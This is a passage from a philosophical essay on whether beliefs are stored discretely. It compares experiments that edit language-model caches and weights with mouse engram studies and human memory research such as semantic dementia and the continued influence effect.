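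The shares in the softmax also suggest what it could mean for Clouseau to use his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel. An entry with a share of 0.7% is almost unused. But the shares are imperfect evidence of use, because a value with a large share may have no effect on later parts of the model. Experiments that change the entries are more informative.

### Deleting and replacing entries

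Each token's cached keys and values have their own place in memory, but each fact may not have its own cache entries. By the time the model calculates a token's keys and values in the upper layers, attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested how much this matters. In one prompt, a shop cancels an order only if its status is pending. Li had models read the prompt with one status, then replaced only the status's cached keys and values with those for a different status. A score of 0 meant the model kept its old decision, and a score of 1 meant it decided as if it had read the new prompt from the start.

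On Llama 3.1 8B the replacement scored −0.03, essentially no effect. Recomputing every entry after the status scored 1. Replacing the entries at eight later positions chosen for their influence scored between 0.74 and 0.79 in three models, while replacing eight random ones scored at most 0.035. The influential positions were often punctuation marks and line breaks.

These later entries contained the decision itself, not only a copy of the status. Li tested this by keeping the status the same and changing one token in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transferring the later entries carried over the reversed decision, but transferring the changed token's entry did not.

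Clouseau may have reached his conclusion some time ago and only been reporting it now. Similarly, Li's models worked out the decision while reading and retrieved it later. But when a model wrote out its reasoning first, replacing the status's own cached entry was enough to change the decision. So the same entry can be used in one process and not in another, even though the weights are the same. Ramsey and colleagues could find no such difference in Network A.

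Li's main tests used simple prompts with one rule and one changeable detail, and the pattern was weaker for questions that just ask for a stated detail. In a check on other model families, eight random positions scored 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the chosen eight, so the decision was less concentrated in those models.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a fact changes. In one example, a text says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The correct answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is now Pixar, though it is still Dark Horse according to the earlier records.

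The researchers hid the old creator record so that no later token could attend to it. With the record visible, Qwen3-32B had answered 97% of the questions about earlier records correctly. The table shows the model's scores with the record hidden.

| Treatment of the cache | Current facts | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|
| Old record hidden | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Old record removed, later entries moved up | 82.5% | 82.2% |
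| Old record hidden, later entries recomputed | 95.7% | 44.8% |

With the record hidden, the model could no longer answer some questions about the past, but it could still answer others because later cache entries carried information from the record. Recomputing those entries without the record removed much of that information and stopped it from interfering with questions about the present. So deleting the entries for a sentence doesn't necessarily delete the belief the model formed by reading it.

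They may also delete too much. In another task, one record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the researchers hid the whole first record, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers, in several cases because they left out the unit or got it wrong. When the researchers hid only the number, every model answered all 60 questions completely.

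Changes to the cache can be more selective. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They found that a small set of keys and values, spread over many layers, linked each name to its place in the family. They then replaced some of the values linked to Alice with values from a similar text about a woman named Daisy. Gemma 3 27B still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but said Beth's mother was Daisy.

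Like the one-way edits that ROME makes to weights, this changed something smaller than a belief.

Qin and colleagues also found that the models mostly stored the stated links and combined them only when asked a question such as who Alice's granddaughter was. That makes the answer a tacit belief, whereas Li's models had already stored the decision in the cache. The difference may arise because a text about a family supports many possible questions, while Li's prompts pointed towards a single decision.

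### The same answer now, different answers later

A model can give the same answer from two cached contexts but respond differently to new evidence. Some difference is reasonable. Suppose someone initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees k heads in n tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability rises to 0.7 in the first case but only to 0.57 in the second.

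In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for unreasonable differences. They gave language models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They chose cases where a model's estimates for the next toss agreed to within 0.02 across the two versions, then added the same 16 tosses to both. Since the list and the count contain the same relevant evidence, both estimates should move by the same amount.

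Of the six models run locally, only Qwen3-32B responded this way. In four others, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list. The cached contexts therefore carried different dispositions, even though asking about the next toss did not reveal the difference.

The researchers varied the text rather than swapping cache entries, so these results don't show which entries made the difference. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, they waited until the model had processed a list of outcomes, then hid the first 48 from all later positions. The model had computed the entries for the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 in view, so if those entries had kept a running count, hiding the earlier ones would have mattered little. But the list kept only 34% of its influence on the prediction and 29% of its resistance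 to new evidence.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models re-estimate from the text each time and keep no count of the evidence. This is compatible with the finding that a model can store its decision about an order, because a running count is harder to keep than a single decision. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, the 64 tosses had about as much influence as they should, whether the prompt listed the tosses or summarized them.

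### When the cache becomes a set of weights

The sum that attention reads from the cache has nearly the same form as the output of a feed-forward layer. In both cases, the model compares an input vector with a set of keys and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by how well each key matches. Each new token in effect adds a hidden unit to such a layer, with its key as the incoming weights and its value as the outgoing weights.

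The resemblance is closer still in linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The output is then (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …, and the model can calculate it without keeping the separate keys and values. It needs only a single matrix S, which it updates at each token and multiplies by the query:

S ← S + vkᵀ

output = Sq

If v is a single number, this is the Hebb rule that stored facts about kangaroos and dogs in the four-weight network. Here, however, the model makes the change itself while it reads, without a trainer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that linear attention is formally equivalent to early-1990s designs in which a slowly trained network sets the "fast weights" of another.

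S has the same limits as other superposed storage. With 128 numbers in each key and value, it has 16,384 numbers however long the text is, while an ordinary cache for one head would hold 2.56 million after 10,000 tokens. At most 128 keys can be mutually orthogonal, and any overlap between keys causes crosstalk. Schlag and colleagues reduced the problem with a version of the delta rule:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

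The model computes the value S already returns for the key, then adds only the difference between the new value and this old one, scaled by a rate β. If a text describes a hotel as open and later as closed, the new value can replace the old one instead of adding to it.

Some current models store information about a conversation partly in separate entries and partly in superposed form. In Qwen3.8-27B, three of every four layers use a more elaborate relative of linear attention, and the rest use ordinary attention. Zhou and colleagues hid a record from this model only in the ordinary layers, because the others had already merged it into a shared state.

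S is hard to classify as either an activation pattern or a set of weights. It changes with every token, as activations do, but it determines how strongly each part of the query affects each part of the output, as weights do.

### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a similar result for ordinary attention. They considered an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and let δ be the difference that the context makes to it. The feed-forward layer gives exactly the same output without the context if we change W by

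ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is a rank-one change, like a ROME edit. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a block modelled on Google's Gemma.

The model never calculates ΔW, however, and the change is different for each token. Suppose the weights are (2, 3), the current token gives a = (1, 0), and the context adds (0, 1). The output is 5 with the context and 2 without it. Changing the weights to (5, 3) also gives 5 without the context. If another token gives a = (2, 0) and the context again adds (0, 1), the output with the context is 7, but the changed weights give 10 without it. No single set of weights can replace the context for both tokens, because the first weight would have to be 5 for one and 3.5 for the other.

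A standing belief should be the same state whichever question someone asks, so this result doesn't show that reading a text gives a model new beliefs in its weights. The result would also hold for a network with random weights, because it follows from the algebra of matrix multiplication. Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed change to the weights, fitted to enough examples, could approximate the effect of a context on new queries, but they tested this only on a one-layer transformer that solved simple numerical problems.

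Other researchers do change the weights while a model reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, their model takes a training step to better predict the text it has just read. This step changes only one feed-forward layer in each of the last quarter of the model's blocks. A second feed-forward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier.

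Their 3-billion-parameter model used longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens, as well as a model with full attention did, judging by how well it predicted the next token. At 128,000 tokens, it was also 2.7 times as fast. But the method compresses what the model reads without trying to keep every detail. A fact from the start of a long document would be superposed with everything else the model had read, so it might be as hard to separate out as a fact the model learned in its original training.

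A cache can also be trained. The method in *Cartridges* (2025) replaces a long text with a small set of keys and values. A language model first writes questions and answers about parts of the text. Gradient descent then adjusts the keys and values, while the model's weights stay frozen, until the model's predictions match those it makes with the text in its prompt. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), the trained cache is 10 to 100 times smaller than the original text's cache.

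These vectors last between conversations and training sets their values, so they play the role of weights, although attention reads them as if they came from tokens. Users can join the caches for several documents and ask about them together, so they can add or leave out what a model has learned from one document as a unit. The method doesn't give each fact within a document its own entry. The researchers also tried using LoRA to store the same information in additional weights, but the trained cache worked better.

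### When the context contradicts the weights

A prompt may contain the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome while the model's weights still favour Paris. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines a model's parametric knowledge as the answer it gives to a question without added context, and a conflict as a context that contradicts that answer.

When a model's context conflicts with what its weights store, neither always determines the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier results that seem to disagree. In a 2021 study, models gave their trained answer 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed the context 96% of the time when the passage made a fluent case for the new answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

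A plausible context can also mislead a model when the task requires knowledge from training. In one such test, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models rely more on their trained knowledge when the text contradicting it is less plausible, and that whether the text helps or harms depends on the task.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that attention heads which favour the context and heads which favour trained knowledge can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. Researchers have looked for heads that always favour one source, but the competition between context and trained knowledge doesn't seem to have a fixed place in the model.

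A model that answers "Rome" because its prompt places the Eiffel Tower there need not believe that the tower is in Rome. The cache would also have entries for that statement if it came from a novel, or if the prompt quoted it as a common mistake, so their presence does not settle whether the model accepts the statement. A person who has read the novel can likewise say where the tower stands in the story while still believing that it is in Paris.

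When Slocum and colleagues challenged models on a false fact from their prompt, the models often abandoned it. This suggests that any belief they had in it was weak, but it doesn't show that they had none, since Price's motorist also believed there was water on the road until he took a second look.

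## Are human standing beliefs stored any more discretely?

A mouse's brain can store two memories in many of the same cells and still lose one without the other. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on a human belief. Human beliefs also seem far from independent, judging by how people lose knowledge through disease and keep using information they know to be false. So it is unclear whether human brains come any closer than language models to having the discrete beliefs that Ramsey, Stich and Garon said common sense requires.

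### Lashley's search

Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in the early twentieth century for the lasting change that an experience makes in the brain. Karl Lashley later spent years looking for engrams in rats. As *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation* describes, he trained rats to run mazes, damaged specific parts of the cerebral cortex, and tested what they remembered. The damage impaired their memory wherever he made it, so he concluded that the engram was spread indiscriminately throughout the brain.

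Lashley's conclusion is close to what Ramsey and colleagues claimed about Network A, but his evidence was weak. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell and touch, so a single injury may leave it with other ways to find its route. Damage is also a poor test of whether memories are separable, as the four-weight network showed. To find out whether a rat could lose one memory and keep another, Lashley needed a way to act on only the cells or connections involved in the first.

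### Switching a memory on with light

Researchers can now tag the cells that are active while an animal learns something, then make those cells fire later. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, did this with mice:

1. Neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos* when they have recently been active. The researchers modified the mice so that these neurons also made a light-sensitive protein.
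2. A drug in the mice's food, doxycycline, blocked the protein. The researchers left the drug out for two days, so only cells active in that period became tagged.
3. During those two days, they put each mouse in a box, played a tone and gave it an electric shock through the floor.
4. They put the drug back in the food and moved the mouse to a different box, where it had never had a shock. An optical fibre then delivered blue light to the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which made the tagged cells fire.

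Frightened mice freeze, so the researchers measured how much of the time each mouse stayed still.

| Cells the light could activate | Mice | Freezing with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged over the two days that included the shock | 12 | About 15% |
| Tagged over one day instead of two | 5 | About 25% |
| Tagged on both sides of the brain instead of one | 6 | About 35% |
| Tagged in the same way, but with no shock | 12 | No increase |
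| None, because the tag did not respond to light | 12 | No increase |
| Tagged in a third box, before the shock | 5 | No increase |

Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to a box where they were shocked. The mice with cells tagged in a third box had also learned to fear the shock box, so they would have frozen too if just any activity in the dentate gyrus could bring back that fear.

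The experiment shows that a small group of cells can trigger a particular memory, but it shows less clearly where the brain stores that memory. The light only produced activity, and something else in the brain made that activity lead to fear. Liu and colleagues think the tagged cells represent the box, and that another structure, the amygdala, links the box with the shock. In network terms, they recreated part of an activation pattern and the existing weights produced the rest of the response, as happened when Meng and colleagues restored a single list of activations in GPT-2 XL.

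In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) used the same technique to make mice fear a harmless box. They tagged cells that were active while the mice explored the box. The next day, they shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze more than control mice did. They showed no such fear of a third box, even if they had visited it before the shocks. However, they were less afraid than control mice of the box where they had actually been shocked, so the procedure did more than add one memory.

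The method worked in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The cells for two different boxes overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. The smaller overlap may have let the mice associate the shock with one box alone. Ramirez and colleagues suggest instead that CA1 may distinguish boxes more by the timing of its cells' activity. The rate of the light pulses may also have mattered, since *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* notes that 4 pulses per second activate memories through CA1 better than 20.

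Even in the dentate gyrus, the two boxes activated some of the same cells. Liu and colleagues found as much overlap as they would expect by chance. If each box activates a random 3% of the cells, then about 3% of the cells active in the first box will also be active in the second. The codes overlap slightly, like the nearly perpendicular directions that a network can use for its features.

### Memories that share cells

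Memories sometimes share more cells than chance would predict. When mice explore two boxes within a day of each other, the two groups of active cells in CA1 overlap more than when the visits are a week apart. *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity* describes an experiment in which mice explored two harmless boxes close together in time and, several days later, received a shock in one of them. The mice became afraid of the other box too.

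A common explanation for why memories become linked is that some neurons are temporarily easier to excite, so two experiences on the same day tend to recruit the same ones. But memories can also become linked later. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* reports that mice updated memories days after forming them, when the cells for different experiences became active together after learning.

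The amount of overlap also depends on other parts of the brain. In *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus*, researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex while mice explored a second box, a week after they had explored the first. The two groups of cells then overlapped more in CA1, but not in the dentate gyrus or in a third area, CA3.

Visiting two boxes on the same day gives a mouse little reason to extend its fear of one to the other. This spread of fear resembles what happened in the two-unit layer, where changing the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome also changed Notre-Dame's scores.

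Yokose, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, tested whether two linked memories depend on the cells they share. They taught mice to dislike a taste and to fear a tone. After both memories had been active together, the taste alone made the mice freeze. Silencing the shared cells in the amygdala largely stopped this, but the mice still disliked the taste and feared the tone. The link could therefore be disrupted without erasing either memory. However, the memories shared only a small population of cells, so silencing these left most of each memory's cells working.

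### Erasing one of two overlapping memories

A stricter test is to leave the shared cells working and change only the connections that one memory uses. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) did this with two fear memories in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*. They taught mice to fear a 7 kHz tone and, five hours later, a 2 kHz tone, ending each 30-second tone with a two-second shock. According to JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, the two memories shared neurons in the lateral amygdala but used different neurons in the auditory cortex.

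The researchers first used drugs to try to erase one of the mice's two fear memories. Recalling a memory makes it easier to disrupt for a while, so they played one of the two tones the mice feared and then injected two drugs into the amygdala. One drug stopped cells from making new proteins, and the other made cells break down more of their existing material. The mice stopped fearing the tone they had just heard but still feared the other one.

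In a second experiment, the researchers tagged the cells that were active during training with the 7 kHz tone, including the fibres that carry signals from those cells into the amygdala. They then sent 900 brief pulses of light to the fibres, one per second for 15 minutes. Slow, repeated stimulation like this weakens synapses, the connections between neurons. Afterwards the mice no longer feared the 7 kHz tone but still feared the 2 kHz tone.

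A neuron corresponds to a unit in an artificial network, and the strength of a synapse corresponds to a connection weight. The two fears therefore shared units but had at least some weights of their own, whereas the propositions in Network A shared nearly all of its weights. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* suggests that, in general, shared neurons may link related memories while separate synapses keep each one specific.

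However, the tones were unusually easy to separate because they reached the amygdala through different cells. "Fish have eggs" could be removed from Network B because it too had its own input units. Two beliefs about a single hotel would share much more of their input.

Suppose one cell stands for the hotel, another for being closed and a third for being old. Each connects with a weight of 1 to a unit that responds only if its total input is at least 2. The unit then responds to both "the hotel is closed" and "the hotel is old". If a researcher sets both weights used by "the hotel is closed" to zero, the total input for "the hotel is old" drops to 1, and both memories are lost. Setting only the weight from "closed" to zero would keep the other memory, but the researcher would have to know which weight to change.

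Most engram experiments cannot test this. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* points out that the usual methods treat each neuron as a single unit and put a light-sensitive protein throughout the cell, regardless of what its different synapses contribute.

### Do synapses store the memory?

Comparing beliefs with connection weights assumes that the brain stores memories in its synapses. A 2015 experiment raised doubts about whether stronger synapses store them. Researchers tagged cells in the dentate gyrus while mice learned to fear a box, then immediately gave some of the mice a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, the treated mice froze much less in the box than the untreated mice, and their tagged cells lacked the strengthened synapses found in the untreated mice.

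But when light activated the tagged cells, the treated mice froze as much as the untreated ones. A day later, back in the original box, the treated mice again showed little fear. Despite the drug, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus also remained especially likely to connect to tagged cells in CA3.

In *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of articles, Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa propose that the pattern of connections between engram cells stores a memory. On this view, strengthening the synapses mainly makes the memory easier to retrieve. The collection's introduction describes "a clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store memories, which suggests that the consensus did not cover how they do so.

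Abdou and colleagues' results partly answer the proposal. When they used only the drug that blocks protein production, the mice became less afraid of the tone, but light could still bring the fear back. When they used both substances, light no longer worked, so the memory seemed to have gone from that circuit. But this treatment had reset both synaptic strength and the functional connections between the engram cells, so the result doesn't show which of them had stored the memory.

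This makes little difference to the comparison with artificial networks, because a missing connection has the same effect as a weight of zero. A list of all the weights therefore also records which units are connected.

If memories were stored in molecules inside the cells, the connections might determine only whether the brain could use a belief, not whether it had one. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) compares molecular models of memory with synaptic models and with models that involve structures larger than a cell. It argues that there may be no single main place where memories are stored, and proposes defining an engram by what it does instead of what it is physically. A dispositional account defines belief in much the same way. The paper also questions the hope that engrams will turn out to be like genes, the example Armstrong used when he identified dispositions with their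 physical bases.

Researchers can also easily mistake a memory that an animal cannot retrieve for one that is gone. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned to fear a box when they were 17 days old and later seemed to forget, showing no sign of the memory in their ordinary behaviour. At 63 days old, they froze when light activated the cells tagged in infancy. Tests of unlearning in language models face the same difficulty.

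### Memories that move and blur

The cells that respond to a thing can change over time even when the animal still recognizes it, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, researchers recorded neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region important for remembering places, while mice explored boxes. They used a miniature microscope on the head to watch an average of about 133 neurons per session. When the mice returned to a box seven days later, the group of cells that responded to it had changed substantially, but it was still more similar to the original group than to the group for a different box.

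Drift can change part of what a cell represents without changing the rest. According to *The hippocampal engram maps experience but not place* (2018), engram cells in CA1 stayed specific to a setting when mice remembered it, but tended to respond to different locations within it.

These findings count against identifying a memory with a fixed set of cells, but they don't show that memories are inseparable from one another. A word processor can move a sentence to new memory addresses many times and still delete it without affecting other sentences. Researchers also usually measure drift in neural activity, which provides only indirect evidence about changes in the connections that store the memory.

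Loss of precision is more of a problem for functional discreteness. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reviews experiments in which mice remembered an event precisely at first and later only its gist. The change depended on the growth of new neurons, which reorganized the connections between the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. Preventing this growth kept memories precise, and promoting it made them general sooner. Yu and DeNardo (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood*, review how engram cells change in four brain regions as memories age. Neuroscientists still do not fully understand these changes, according to *Dynamic memory engrams* (2025).

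Most standing beliefs are much older than the memories in these experiments. The theory of complementary learning systems also implies that stored information becomes less separate over time. If so, the newly learned fears that Abdou and colleagues studied are a poor guide to how discretely standing beliefs are stored.

### From a fear to a belief

Like a standing belief, a mouse's fear of a box lasts while the mouse does other things and affects more than one kind of behaviour. In a further experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, mice with a false fear of one chamber chose to spend their time in another. But Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed can lead him to doubt a witness, cancel a booking or look for a restaurant, depending on what else he believes and wants. None of the mouse experiments tests whether a memory can combine with others in this way.

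Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and researchers can use the electrodes to record from single neurons. Some neurons, which neuroscientists call concept cells, respond to many different pictures of one person or place, and even to the written name. The best-known example responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

Each person or place is very unlikely to have a cell of its own. Researchers can record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the region and show only a small number of pictures. If each neuron responded to just one thing and each thing had just one neuron, they would almost never find a neuron that responded to one of the pictures. *When shared concept cells support associations* also notes that one neuron can respond to several related concepts, such as several places. When people learn to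 associate an unrelated person and place, the groups of cells for the two can come to overlap.

Concept cells correspond at most to parts of beliefs. If someone has a group of cells for the Eiffel Tower, presumably all their beliefs about the tower involve those cells. Neurons shared with the group for Paris might show that the person associates the two, but the person could do so whether they believed the tower was in Paris or had just heard someone deny it. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation in language models.

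Semantic dementia also suggests that people store related facts in overlapping form. The disease gradually damages the front of the temporal lobes. People with it lose knowledge about words, objects and animals, while their memory of recent events often remains fairly good. They tend to lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. Some patients draw ducks with four legs, and someone might call a zebra a horse and, as the disease gets worse, just an animal.

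If the brain stored each fact about ducks separately, we might expect damage to leave gaps in what the patient knew. The four legs seem instead to come from what the patient knows about other animals. Overlapping codes would produce this pattern, because they make knowledge of features most animals share more resistant to damage than knowledge of features peculiar to ducks. A defender of separate storage can reply that the patient has lost the fact about ducks and is guessing from the facts that remain. As with Lashley's rats, the damage is also too crude to show whether a more precise change could remove a single fact.

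Healthy people can also be misled by what they have learned about related things. *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain* describes experiments in which people study a list of words such as "snow", "cold" and "dark", and later wrongly report that it included "winter". The four-weight network likewise gave an answer about wombats without being trained on them. In other experiments, people who had learned two word lists sometimes said that words from the second were on the first.

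### Information that people have taken back

People often keep using information after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a cupboard there contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction stating that the cupboard was empty. Many can repeat the correction when asked, yet still mention the paint when they explain why there was so much smoke.

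One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story, since without the paint nothing explains the smoke. The effect is usually weaker if the correction also gives another cause, such as arson. Another explanation is that people store both the original report and the correction, and sometimes retrieve only the original.

The language models Li studied made a similar mistake when they kept their old decision after he changed an order's status in the cache. Edited models also often miss the consequences of a new fact. Missing a consequence is therefore not enough to show that a system has no beliefs, unless we accept that people have none either.

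The continued influence effect is some evidence that people's beliefs are discrete. Someone who gives up the belief about the paint but keeps a conclusion they drew from it has lost one belief without losing another that depended on it. On the common-sense view of belief, people can do this, though it is a mistake.

If people store both reports, however, it is less clear that the person ever lost the belief. They may have one standing belief that the paint was there and another that it was not, with the question determining which one comes to mind. Schwitzgebel would probably say this case has no simple answer.

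### What a memory trace has to do

Philosophers of memory also dispute a related question, whether memory traces must be separate. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that remembering an event requires a causal connection between the original experience and the present recollection, sustained by a memory trace. Someone who had forgotten a childhood holiday and later learned about it from their parents could describe it correctly without remembering it.

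Sarah Robins has argued that distributed traces like those in connectionist networks do not fit this theory. If the same weights store many events, recollecting one event depends on a structure that all of them helped shape, and no separate part of that structure preserves the connection to that event. Her objection resembles Ramsey and colleagues' complaint about Clouseau.

The four-weight network suggests a partial reply. Its answer about kangaroos depended on a property of the weights that the fact about dogs did not affect, so a shared store can contain something specific to one item. It is less clear whether that property would preserve a connection with a particular past event, since training on different events could produce the same property.

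Having a standing belief requires less than remembering a particular event. Price could have gone on believing that Rome was founded in 753 BC after forgetting every lesson in which he heard it. Superposed storage could therefore be an obstacle to remembering particular events but not to having beliefs.

### Do brains meet the standard?

Ramsey and colleagues' standard was that a person can gain or lose one belief on its own, and that one belief can cause an action while another has no effect. Abdou and colleagues have shown that mice can lose one simple fear memory on its own. Their experiment also provides a simple version of Clouseau's case, because either fear makes a mouse freeze. A mouse that had lost its fear of the 7 kHz tone still froze at the 2 kHz tone, so its fear of the 2 kHz tone could cause freezing without the other fear.

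No experiment has shown the same for the storage of human beliefs. The methods used on mice require genetic changes and optical fibres in the brain, and Josselyn and Tonegawa describe helping people with memory disorders as a long-term goal of engram research. Our main reason for thinking that human beliefs are discrete is still the one Ramsey and colleagues started from, that people seem to forget single things, as Henry did. This evidence is about what people can do, and it would be the same whether each belief had its own synapses or shared them with thousands of others.

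We have more direct evidence about storage in language models than in people. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed a single Python abbreviation from a model's weights, but nobody has done this with a fact in a person's synapses. We therefore can't dismiss the idea that networks have beliefs by pointing to their shared weights and assuming that our own beliefs are stored separately.
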